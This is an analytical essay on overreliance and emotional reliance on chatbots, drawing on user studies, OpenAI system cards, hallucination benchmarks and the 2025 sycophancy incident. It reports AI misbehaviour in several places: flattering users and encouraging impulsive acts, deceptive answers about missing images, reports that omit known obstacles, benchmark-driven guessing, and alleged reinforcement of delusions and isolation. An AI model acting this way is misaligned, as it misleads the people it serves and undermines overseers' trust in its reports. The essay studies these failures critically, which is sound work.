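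Users were slightly more likely to question an answer that expressed uncertainty. The probability of checking it, relative to accepting it, was 10% higher than for other answers, and the probability of challenging it was 4% higher. These effects are far smaller than those in *Relying on the Unreliable*, where changing the phrase could move reliance from 4% to 96%. Part of the reason is that participants there had little information except the phrase, whereas real users also have the rest of the answer and their own purposes. Real models may also hedge about things their users don't care about. Users were more likely to question answers on technical help than on writing. The topic, purpose and stage of a conversation predicted their reactions better than the answer's features did, though neither predicted them well.

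Users who had just questioned an answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one. Most of this difference arose because some conversations contained a lot of questioning throughout. In the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. The order of turns explained only a little of the difference, so the data do not show users becoming much more or less vigilant during a conversation. The data also do not link each user's conversations over months, which is the timescale of OpenAI's prediction.

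The same data can't be used to calculate a rate of overreliance, because Biswas and Lin did not determine which answers were right. Many of the users who carried on may have been wise to do so, and others may have checked elsewhere without mentioning it. The answers often gave little help to users who wanted to check them within the chat. The researchers' software detected an appeal to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the answers (the true figure may be nearer a fifth, because the detector made mistakes) and a web address in 1.33%. Users could instead ask "Are you sure?", but the reply would come from the same system that made the claim.

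A laboratory study has recorded how inattentive users behave. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, logged the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people, mostly students, who worked with a GPT-4 chatbot. The participants ranked 15 items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted errors in the chatbot's answers, including 11 in the article summary and 20 in the travel advice, and instructed the chatbot to defend them. For the article and the trip, they measured overreliance by the share of planted errors that appeared in a participant's final work. For the survival task, they measured it by how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it.

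Liu and colleagues cut the logs into segments of 10 to 60 seconds, grouped similar segments by computer and looked for groups in which overreliance was unusually high or low. They found five patterns:

- On the trip, people who relied too much copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who relied less did so one to three times and tended to edit what they had pasted.
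- On the article and the trip, some people who relied less began by reading the task closely before they turned to the chatbot.
- On the survival ranking, people who relied too much went back to the chatbot for each item. The others read its answer once and then did the ranking themselves.
- On the article, people who relied too much skimmed and pasted long passages near the end, where the others edited particular words.
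- Some who relied too much on the survival ranking paused for a long time and rewrote their question, then accepted the wrong answer anyway.

The last pattern is the most troubling for anyone who hopes hedges will solve the problem, because these people apparently already had doubts and the chatbot's answers dispelled them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) separates scepticism, verification and reliance when it compares earlier studies. This pattern shows why the distinction is useful, since a hedge may make people sceptical without leading them to verify the answer.

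The patterns are correlations from a single session of about an hour and a half. Careful readers may know more about the subject, and copying a whole paragraph is harmless if the paragraph is right. But a developer could test OpenAI's prediction by recording the same signs over months, with users' consent, to see whether people edit less and paste more as they get used to a model.

### What laboratory tasks cannot show

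The usual measures of reliance don't work well for chatbots, because a conversation has no single moment of decision and often no agreed right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues, including Lama Ahmad of OpenAI, add that a user may accept a chatbot's argument but reject its conclusion, which makes it unclear whether the user relied on the chatbot.

Ibrahim and colleagues want researchers to track source clicks and later outcomes, follow reliance turn by turn, and measure how confident users feel and how much they learn. For written work, researchers could count the changes needed to turn the model's draft into the user's final version, as a fraction of the text's length. For factual tasks, they suggest planting errors and plotting how often people rely on answers against how often those answers are right. If users relied on 90% of a model's legal answers when only 60% were correct, the graph would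 show overreliance.

Some of these measures have the same weakness as agreement. If a user changes ten words in a 100-word draft, the count is the same whether those words were the draft's only errors or its only correct figures. Liu's study comes closer to what Ibrahim and colleagues want because it records the whole interaction and includes errors that the researchers could trace into the final work.

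Planting errors has a drawback, however, because a chatbot told to defend a falsehood differs from an ordinary one, which may well back down when a user objects. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the researchers told the assistant that it could lie but could not change the answer it was arguing for. This design can show how easily such an assistant misleads people, but it is weaker evidence about a model that is meant to be accurate and sometimes fails.

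The frequency of errors matters too. Kim's system was wrong half the time, and someone who notices that may become suspicious of everything it says. A chatbot that is wrong once in fifty answers may never arouse that suspicion. Researchers presumably avoid realistic error rates because they would need far more participants or far longer sessions to collect enough errors.

Paid participants also have different motives from ordinary users. A person asking about their own symptoms has much more reason to check the answer than someone earning five dollars for eight medical questions, but may also badly want a particular answer to be true. The man who poisoned himself with bromide cared about his health and still followed his plan for three months. We can't tell from laboratory results whether higher stakes would raise or lower the rates in the tables above.

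### The cost of relying too little

Ignoring correct advice also lowers users' accuracy. In Kim's experiment, people who saw the system's unhedged answers were right 88.5% of the time when the system was right, compared with 77.9% for people without it. Correct answers therefore raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points, while wrong ones lowered it by 31.7 points. If those effects stayed the same as the system improved, using it would raise users' overall accuracy once it was right more than about 75% of the time. At 90% accuracy, users would get about 83% of the questions right with the system and 77% without it.

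People can overrely on a model, accepting most of its errors, and still be better off than they would be if they stopped using it. This is a reason to be wary of remedies that lower trust in all of a model's answers. Ibrahim and colleagues mention research on "algorithm aversion", in which people avoid or ignore a system whose recommendations are accurate, sometimes because they have seen it make mistakes. A few memorable errors or frequent unnecessary hedges could have the same effect on chatbot users.

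Underreliance does more harm as models become more accurate, because more of the answers that users reject are right. It also harms some people more than others, since an expert who ignores a chatbot can usually work out the answer, while a person with no doctor or lawyer to ask may have no good alternative. Kim and colleagues therefore warn regulators against requiring hedges everywhere and advise developers to test their wording on users before release.

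## How did later system cards treat confident errors?

After GPT-4, OpenAI measured confident errors more carefully but gradually stopped asking whether people believe them. The GPT-4 system card has separate sections on hallucinations and overreliance. By early 2025, OpenAI discussed factual errors mainly under hallucinations, where it reported how often a model was wrong.

### From GPT-4V to GPT-6.2

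In its September 2023 system card for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that reads images, OpenAI concluded that the model was unfit for any medical function and too unreliable to identify dangerous compounds or foods. Outside experts had found that it might read a medical scan correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, and that it made scientific errors in an authoritative tone. Be My Eyes, an app for blind people that had tried the model, told its users not to rely on it for reading prescriptions or crossing the street. One of its testers complained that the model had very confidently described a menu item that did not exist, an error that a blind person can't catch by looking at the menu.

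OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) uses the word "over-reliance" in a section on emotional reliance. The section warns that hallucinations may already lead people to misplace their trust, and that the model's humanlike voice could make this worse. It uses "over-reliance" for a different concern, about a model that completes tasks for people and remembers their details. The card reports no test of either concern. A separate section on health reports that GPT-4o improved on the previous model in 21 of 22 medical evaluations, but acknowledges that these measured clinical knowledge and not usefulness in real clinical work.

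A month later, OpenAI came closer to the original concern in the card for o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Red teamers had found the model more convincing than GPT-4o in some fields because its answers were more detailed, and OpenAI wrote that people might therefore rely more on its hallucinations. OpenAI (2025) repeated part of that passage in its card for GPT-4.5, again calling for more work on hallucinations in fields such as chemistry, but left out the remark about trust. This may be because the remark had come from human red teamers, and for GPT-4.5 OpenAI mostly reused test prompts from earlier red teaming instead of recruiting people to attack the new model.

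| Card | Heading for factual errors | Overreliance or trust under that heading | What OpenAI measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Hallucinations; Overreliance | A full section on excessive trust | How often the model hallucinated |
| GPT-4V, September 2023 | Scientific proficiency; medical advice | Warnings against medical and other high-risk use | No error rate, only experts' examples |
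| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Anthropomorphization and Emotional Reliance | "Over-reliance" and "miscalibrated trust" | Neither |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Hallucination evaluations | Detailed answers may make people rely on errors | Wrong answers to factual questions |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Hallucination evaluations | None | Wrong answers to questions about people |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Hallucinations; Deception | None | False claims in answers; answers to impossible tasks |
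| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Hallucinations | None | Errors in conversations where users had caught an earlier model's mistake |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | Blocker Deception | Concerns the model's honesty | Whether the model reports obstacles it met |

The hallucinations heading has stayed the same. It also appears in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, and in two cards from October 2026, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

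Under the heading "Blocker Deception", OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers a kind of confident error that a fact-checker could miss. Suppose a model fixes nine of ten bugs and reports only those nine. Every sentence in its report is true, but the user will probably think the job is finished. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

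### What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI's simplest tests consist of short questions with one right answer, about people in PersonQA and about many kinds of facts in SimpleQA. A model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline, and the hallucination rate is the share of questions it answers wrongly. On PersonQA, GPT-4.5 answered 78% of the questions correctly and 19% wrongly, while o1 answered 55% correctly and 20% wrongly. Their hallucination rates are almost identical, but the figures imply that o1 declined about a quarter of the questions and GPT-4.5 about 3%.

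People mostly don't ask ChatGPT quiz questions, so for GPT-5 OpenAI also used prompts that resembled real conversations. As OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains, a language model with web access picked out the factual claims in each answer and looked for minor and major errors. The models under test could search the web too. The results are in a chart titled *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. It pairs each GPT-5 model with the one it replaced:

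| | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 12.7% | 4.5% | 12.9% | 9.6% |
| Answers with at least one major error | 22.0% | 4.8% | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Correct claims per answer | 7.7 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 5.9 |

The reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, made far fewer errors than o3 while stating nearly as many correct facts, so it did not improve merely by saying less. Saying less may account for a little of the smaller improvement in gpt-5-main, which stated 13% fewer correct facts than GPT-4o.

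To check the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge the same claims. They agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. OpenAI offers this as a reason to trust the grader. It is also a small piece of evidence about overreliance, because people missed errors even when their task was to judge each claim.

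To test longer answers, OpenAI used prompts from two public benchmarks: LongFact, for detailed accounts of things or concepts, and FActScore, for biographies. One run of o3 listed the claims in each answer, and other runs checked them online in batches of ten. By this measure, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, with or without web access.

OpenAI classified some confident errors as deception. In one test, it asked models questions about charts that it had removed. The right response was to point out that the image was missing, but o3 gave a deceptive answer 87% of the time, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking. When the web-browsing tool was broken, the rates were 61% and 11%. The improvement was modest on AbstentionBench, which contains questions that nobody could answer properly as asked. o3 abstained on 44% of the questions where it should have, and gpt-5-thinking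 on 53%.

The hallucination test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI had Astra answer in the same conversations, then counted how often it made any error and how often it repeated the one the user had reported. Astra did both substantially less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use because it chose difficult conversations.

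This test again takes users into account, but only those who noticed something wrong. An error that fooled everyone who saw it would never get a conversation into the test, though the count of all errors might include a similar one by chance.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that benchmarks encourage models to guess when they are unsure. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a question asks for a stranger's birthday, a model that picks a date at random has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while a model that admits ignorance has none. Developers who compete on such scores come to prefer models that guess, much as students learn to answer every question on an exam that doesn't penalise mistakes.

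They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3. If a model is 60% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.6 points, so it should decline. At 80%, its expected score is 0.8 − (0.2 × 3) = 0.2 points, so it should answer. The break-even point is 75%. To make a model answer only when its confidence is above t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t).

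OpenAI's SimpleQA results for GPT-5 show how much the choice of penalty matters. The models had no web access. The table gives results per 100 questions, and the refusals and scores follow from OpenAI's published rates:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 | −56 |
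| o3 | 54 | 46 | 0 | 8 | −84 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 | 15 | −65 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini narrowly beats gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini also beats the larger gpt-5-thinking, which answers far more questions correctly but gets almost all the rest wrong instead of declining them. At that penalty, a model that declined every question would score higher than all four.

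The right penalty for a confident error depends on who is asking. A wrong dose may harm a patient much more than a wrong date harms a pub quiz player, who loses one point. A developer who sets the same penalty for everybody is making an assumption about users, and so is a benchmark designer who sets no penalty.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* reports OpenAI's view that language models will always hallucinate to some extent. In that view, models should detect when an answer is uncertain and then use a tool, ask for help or stop instead of guessing.

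### How often do current models guess?

Current models vary widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, which it introduced in November 2025 with 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The test's main score subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", but defines it differently from OpenAI, as the share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly that it answered wrongly instead of declining. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking got 40 of every 100 questions wrong and declined 5, so OpenAI reports a hallucination rate of 40%. By Artificial Analysis's definition, the rate would be 40 out of 45, or 89%.

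Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These differences are large enough to matter even though the firm ran the Claude and GPT models at maximum effort and Carbon at high effort.

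GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it either got wrong or declined, not among all its answers. If two models each answered 70 of 100 questions correctly, one with Astra's rate would get about 18 of the other 30 wrong and decline 12, while one with Argon's rate would get about one wrong and decline 29.

A capable model apparently doesn't have to guess often. According to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon are close in general ability, scoring 62 and 60 on Artificial Analysis's overall index, but Astra guesses about five times as often when it lacks the answer. Developers also complained that GPT-6.2 hallucinated more, according to the same report. These launch-day impressions are weak evidence of a trend, though they are consistent with Astra's high guessing rate.

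### Could overreliance hold back a release?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tracks and what it must do before releasing a model that has them. Overreliance has never been one of its tracked categories.

The first version, from December 2023, covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. If a model scored above medium in any of them, OpenAI would not deploy it until safeguards brought the score down. In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the list to biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated High in one of these needs safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI still used these three categories in 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates that model High in biological and chemical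 capabilities and in cybersecurity. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model OpenAI released with a High rating in self-improvement.

Persuasion was the hazard on the framework's list closest to overreliance, because OpenAI tested it by measuring how a model affected people's beliefs. To test GPT-4o's voice, it surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races. Audio clips from the model shifted their opinions 78% as much as clips from a human, and conversations with the model 65% as much as conversations with a human. A week later, both effects had almost vanished. Persuasion differs from overreliance because it involves somebody trying to change a person's mind, but OpenAI had shown that it could run a large experiment on users before a release. In 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework and left it to the Model Spec, the usage policies and its investigations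 of misuse.

OpenAI's criteria help explain why overreliance was never on the list of tracked risks. Under the 2025 version, a tracked risk must be measurable and capable of causing severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be sudden or impossible to remedy. Overreliance usually causes small harms to many people over a long time, as when users make slightly worse decisions every week, so the total harm might be large but wouldn't be sudden.

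Confident errors can still delay a release in another way. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model sycophantic. It then promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could measure them only indirectly. These are all properties of the model, so a model could pass every check and still be released to users who accept nearly all of its remaining errors.

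### Two other lists of AI risks

Other organisations had to decide whether to treat unnoticed errors as a problem with the model or with the user. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes advice on software security, included Overreliance in its 2023 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, and defined it as people or systems depending on a model without enough oversight. OWASP replaced Overreliance with Misinformation in the 2025 edition.

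The project's leaders explain several other changes in their introduction to the 2025 edition, but not this one. The entry suggests their reasoning. In it, the vulnerability is false but credible output, hallucination is a major cause, and overreliance is a related issue that makes the damage worse. This suits readers who build software and can fix an application more easily than they can change how people use it. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker learns which non-existent software packages a coding assistant tends to recommend, then publishes malicious packages under those names. The attack needs both the false recommendation and a programmer who installs the package without checking. OWASP's remedies still involve the user, and include human review, clear warnings and training.

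The *Generative AI Profile*, a voluntary risk-management guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July 2024, lists confident errors and over-reliance under separate categories, out of twelve in total. "Confabulation" is false content that a model states confidently. "Human-AI Configuration" covers how people and systems work together, including over-reliance, automation bias, emotional entanglement and the opposite problem of avoiding a useful system.

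NIST's reason is that people often lack detailed knowledge of how these systems work. Some experts may therefore reject help that would benefit them, while other people may rely on the systems too much as the systems become more complex and reliable. OpenAI made a similar prediction about overreliance on GPT-4. With two categories, an organisation that has reduced its model's error rate still has to consider what its staff do with the remaining errors. But "Human-AI Configuration" is so broad that an organisation could address part of it, for example by banning chatbots that pretend to be human, and never consider the errors people fail to notice.

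### Is an error rate enough?

The best argument for OpenAI's approach is that the company can train a model to lower its error rate. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave the model tasks it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting that, and the deception rates fell. OpenAI can also repeat an error test on each new model within days. Measuring users' trust requires participants, planted errors and perhaps months of observation, and the result may be out of date by the time the next model is released.

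A large drop in errors can also help users even if they accept every error that remains. Between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, the share of answers with a major error fell from 22.0% to 4.8%. If people accepted more than about 22% of o3's major errors, they would accept fewer with gpt-5-thinking even if they caught none of its errors. They probably accepted far more than that, since Steyvers's participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time.

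This calculation assumes that people keep asking the same questions, but someone who finds that a model has become reliable about recipes may start asking it about medicines, where each error does more harm.

Smaller improvements are less reassuring. On SimpleQA, wrong answers fell only from 52% with GPT-4o to 47% with gpt-5-main. If users accepted 80% of GPT-4o's errors and 89% of gpt-5-main's, they would accept about as many errors as before. OpenAI's cards give no acceptance rate for either model, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

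OpenAI could fill part of this gap without a long study. With users' consent, experts could check a random sample of conversations in which nobody had flagged an error, and record which false claims users questioned and which they repeated or built on in later messages. This would miss what users did after closing the chat, but it would include the errors that the GPT-6 Astra test leaves out.

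## How did emotional reliance become a safety category?

Emotional reliance became a safety category in October 2025, when OpenAI added it to the baseline tests it runs before releasing a model. OpenAI uses the term for unhealthy attachment to a model or dependence on it for emotional support. In 2023 the company had mentioned dependence only as part of overreliance, and dealt with it mainly by advising developers. By 2025 ChatGPT had a humanlike voice and hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI had accidentally released a version that flattered them.

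### From tone to attachment

In the overreliance section of the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI asked developers to describe the model to users carefully, without misleading claims or any suggestion that it was human, and to consider how changes in its style, tone or apparent personality might affect people. OpenAI said this was to prevent dependency. The section does not discuss loneliness or affection, and by "dependency" OpenAI seems to have meant dependence on the model's answers and help.

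GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, made it harder to leave the question of personality to developers. It can answer speech in about a third of a second, roughly as fast as a person would. Between March and June 2024, more than 100 outside testers tested versions of it for risks that included anthropomorphism, or treating a machine as if it had human qualities. In these tests and in trials with internal users, OpenAI noticed people talking as if they had formed a bond with the model, and it published one example: "This is our last day together."

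OpenAI thought such remarks looked harmless but wanted to know what would happen over longer periods. It thought company from a model might help lonely people but might also weaken healthy relationships. OpenAI adds in a footnote that some people may turn to a model because they prefer it and others because they have nobody else. The difference matters because the second group has fewer relationships to lose. OpenAI also wondered whether people who get used to interrupting GPT-4o, which they can do at any time, might start interrupting each other.

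OpenAI proposed to study emotional reliance among more varied users, through its own and independent academic research, and to examine how voice combined with the model's other features might change behaviour. In the card's conclusion, it called the risk "emotional overreliance", keeping the older term. Overreliance had mostly been a concern about models that are sometimes wrong, but a person can become attached even to a model that never makes a mistake.

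### What the March 2025 studies found

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies in March 2025. Lama Ahmad, who had led the expert red teaming of GPT-4, co-wrote both.

The first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, so that nobody had to read them. It also surveyed more than 4,000 users. Emotional conversations were rare, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of them. Very heavy users were more likely to report signs of dependence, and some heavy users of the voice mode were more likely to say they considered ChatGPT a friend.

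The second, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reported a four-week experiment in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of the person's choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

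Voice initially seemed better than text, since people who talked to the chatbot were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. This advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence, which suggests that people may come to depend on ChatGPT by asking it for practical help all day, not only by confiding in it.

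In every group, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. People with a stronger tendency to become attached to others ended up lonelier, and people who trusted the chatbot more ended up more emotionally dependent on it. The finding about trust is the best evidence that emotional reliance and the older kind of overreliance are related, though it comes from an exploratory analysis.

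The experiment cannot show that heavy use caused any of this. The researchers randomly assigned people a voice and topic, so differences between those groups are probably effects of the voice or topic. But participants chose how long to use the chatbot beyond the minimum, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, lonely people may have used it more, or both. No group went without a chatbot, so the experiment also can't show whether using ChatGPT at all is good or bad for people. It lasted four weeks, which is a short time for dependence to develop.

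### The flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model praised bad ideas, and according to OpenAI it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling back the update three days later.

OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in a post on May 2. It had added a training score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which weakened the influence of the main score that had been keeping sycophancy in check. In a made-up example, an honest answer gets 0.8 on the main score and 0.5 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher if only the main score counts, but the flattering one scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, if users' reactions make up 40% of the total. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher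 data. Each change had looked helpful by itself, but OpenAI thought that together they had probably made the model too sycophantic.

OpenAI's release tests missed the problem because none of them measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec already had a rule against it. The new model did well on the automated tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. But people generally like being flattered, so their approval was poor evidence that nothing was wrong. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

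OpenAI wrote in the same post that sycophancy could raise safety concerns about mental health and "emotional over-reliance". It said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. It promised to make this use a larger part of its safety work.

OpenAI worked on flattery first because it is easier to measure than attachment. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI graded answers for sycophancy and used the grades in training. On OpenAI's own test, where lower is better, the main chat model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. Users may still become attached to a less flattering model because it is always available and never gets tired of listening.

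### Lawsuits and reports of delusions

By the summer of 2025, newspapers had reported on people who came to believe, after long conversations with ChatGPT, they had made great scientific discoveries or uncovered conspiracies. Such reports rarely establish whether the chatbot caused a delusion or reinforced an existing one. On August 4, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

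Three days later, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. So many users protested that the company soon brought the old model back for paying subscribers. Some preferred its writing, but others described the change as losing a friend.

That same month, in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide alleged that ChatGPT had become his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused his death. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, alleging harms that included suicides and delusions. The plaintiffs would have to prove these claims, which concern more than emotional reliance. But the isolation from family alleged in *Raine* closely resembles what OpenAI began testing for that autumn.

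### What changed in October 2025

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, and described the work on October 27 in a blog post and an addendum to the GPT-5 system card. When it launched GPT-5 in August, it had said it was still working on better benchmarks for emotional distress. It now had two new tests, one for emotional reliance and one for delusions, psychosis and mania, and announced that both would join its standard safety tests for future models.

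OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) distinguishes healthy use from signs of "exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships", well-being or obligations. Under this definition, someone who stops answering friends' messages because ChatGPT is easier to talk to may have a problem, while someone who enjoys chatting with it and also sees friends does not.

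OpenAI turned the definition into detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing good and bad replies to such users. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal replies, rated the models' replies or advised on the approach. They came from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. OpenAI then trained the model on the desired behaviour and measured the results.

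OpenAI published an example of the kind of reply it wanted. A user tells ChatGPT that they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model thanks them and says it is "really glad you enjoy talking with me". It then points them towards other people, explaining that it is there to add to what others give them and that they deserve connection with others too. It ends by asking why talking to it feels easier, which keeps the conversation going. A stricter author might have left out the quoted line and the question, given that OpenAI had warned developers in 2023 against implying that a model is human.

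OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains the scoring. A language model reads each reply and checks whether it breaks OpenAI's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT. The score is the share of replies that do not. OpenAI published three kinds of result on emotional reliance:

| How OpenAI measured it | Earlier model | Result for the October 3 model |
|---|---|---|
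| A language model graded replies in difficult conversations | GPT-5, August 15 version | Acceptable replies rose from 50.7% to 97.6% |
| OpenAI estimated the rate in recent real conversations | GPT-5, August 15 version | About 80% fewer replies that fell short |
| Clinicians rated 507 replies in difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |

The same update made the model slightly worse on short factual questions, raising its rate of wrong answers from 49% to 52%, so a change that helps with one kind of overreliance may not help with the other.

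### How good is the evidence?

The model probably did improve, since all three measures moved in the same direction, but the first row of the table overstates the improvement. OpenAI built the test around cases in which its existing models were not giving ideal replies. If two equally good models each gave a bad reply to a random 10% of messages, and a tester gave the second model only the messages the first had failed, the second would get about 90% of them right and look far better. OpenAI acknowledges that choosing cases this way lowered the initial scores, and that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

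The clinicians' result is less favorable: they found 42% fewer unacceptable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. They probably either applied a stricter standard than the automated grader or saw harder cases. The grader found 2.4% of the new model's replies unacceptable. If the clinicians had applied the same standard to the same conversations, a 42% reduction would mean that GPT-4o had failed only about 4% of the time, which is hard to believe of conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty.

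The clinicians also disagreed with one another. Across emotional reliance, suicide and other mental health topics, they reached the same verdict on a reply between 71% and 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair agreement. For about one reply in four, the verdict depended on who was judging. An automated grader can be more consistent, but only because it applies a single view of what a good reply is, and that view is OpenAI's. OpenAI wrote the policies and taxonomies, trained the model to follow them and ran the tests. Clinicians reviewed the definitions, but no outside group repeated the measurements.

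The number of people affected is even less certain. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. It estimated that the same share of users have conversations that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which Bentley et al. (2026) put at roughly 1.2 million people a week. The number of people with possible signs of attachment would therefore be about the same, and some people belong to both groups.

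OpenAI warns that with anything so rare, a small change in the method can greatly change the estimate. Suppose that 15 of every 10,000 users are attached to ChatGPT, and that two detectors each catch 90% of them and are right about more than 99% of users overall. If the first detector wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else, it will flag about 24 people in total, for an estimate of 0.24%. If the second wrongly flags 0.5% of everybody else, it will flag about 63 people, for an estimate of 0.63%, which is more than four times the true figure.

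The 0.15% also does not measure the share of users whom ChatGPT harms, because some people who sound attached may be doing well, and others who have withdrawn from their friends may never mention it in a chat.

In August 2026 the independent research organisation Transluce published an evaluation of how chatbots handle mental health crises, a neighbouring category. It tested 77 model versions from several developers in more than 50,000 simulated conversations. GPT-4o and two other older models reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations, compared with 2% to 36% for the newest models. This supports OpenAI's account of improvement in that area. But the simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, so the results are weak evidence of how the models treat a lonely user who is in no immediate danger. Transluce also relied partly on OpenAI and Anthropic,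 which supplied anonymised information about real users and special access to their chatbots.

### Voice still scores lowest

OpenAI kept its promise to make emotional reliance a standard test, and its November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1 lists it among the baseline evaluations the company runs before deployment.

Voice, the feature that had prompted the concern in 2024, has been harder to fix. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers two voice models from July 2026 that can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI tested them on recordings from users who had agreed to share their conversations, and on artificial speech that it generated to cover difficult cases. The scores for emotional reliance are again the share of acceptable replies:

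| | Previous voice model | GPT-Live-1 | Previous small voice model | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users' speech | 88% | 82% | 78% | 78% |
| Artificial speech | 72% | 91% | 72% | 89% |

On real speech, neither new model scored better on emotional reliance than the one it replaced. The larger one scored six points lower, though OpenAI says the difference is not statistically significant. OpenAI had chosen these recordings because the older models had handled such cases badly, which should have favoured the new ones. Both new models also scored lower on emotional reliance than on any of the other five categories tested on real speech. On illegal behaviour, by contrast, GPT-Live-1 scored 97%, up from 74%.

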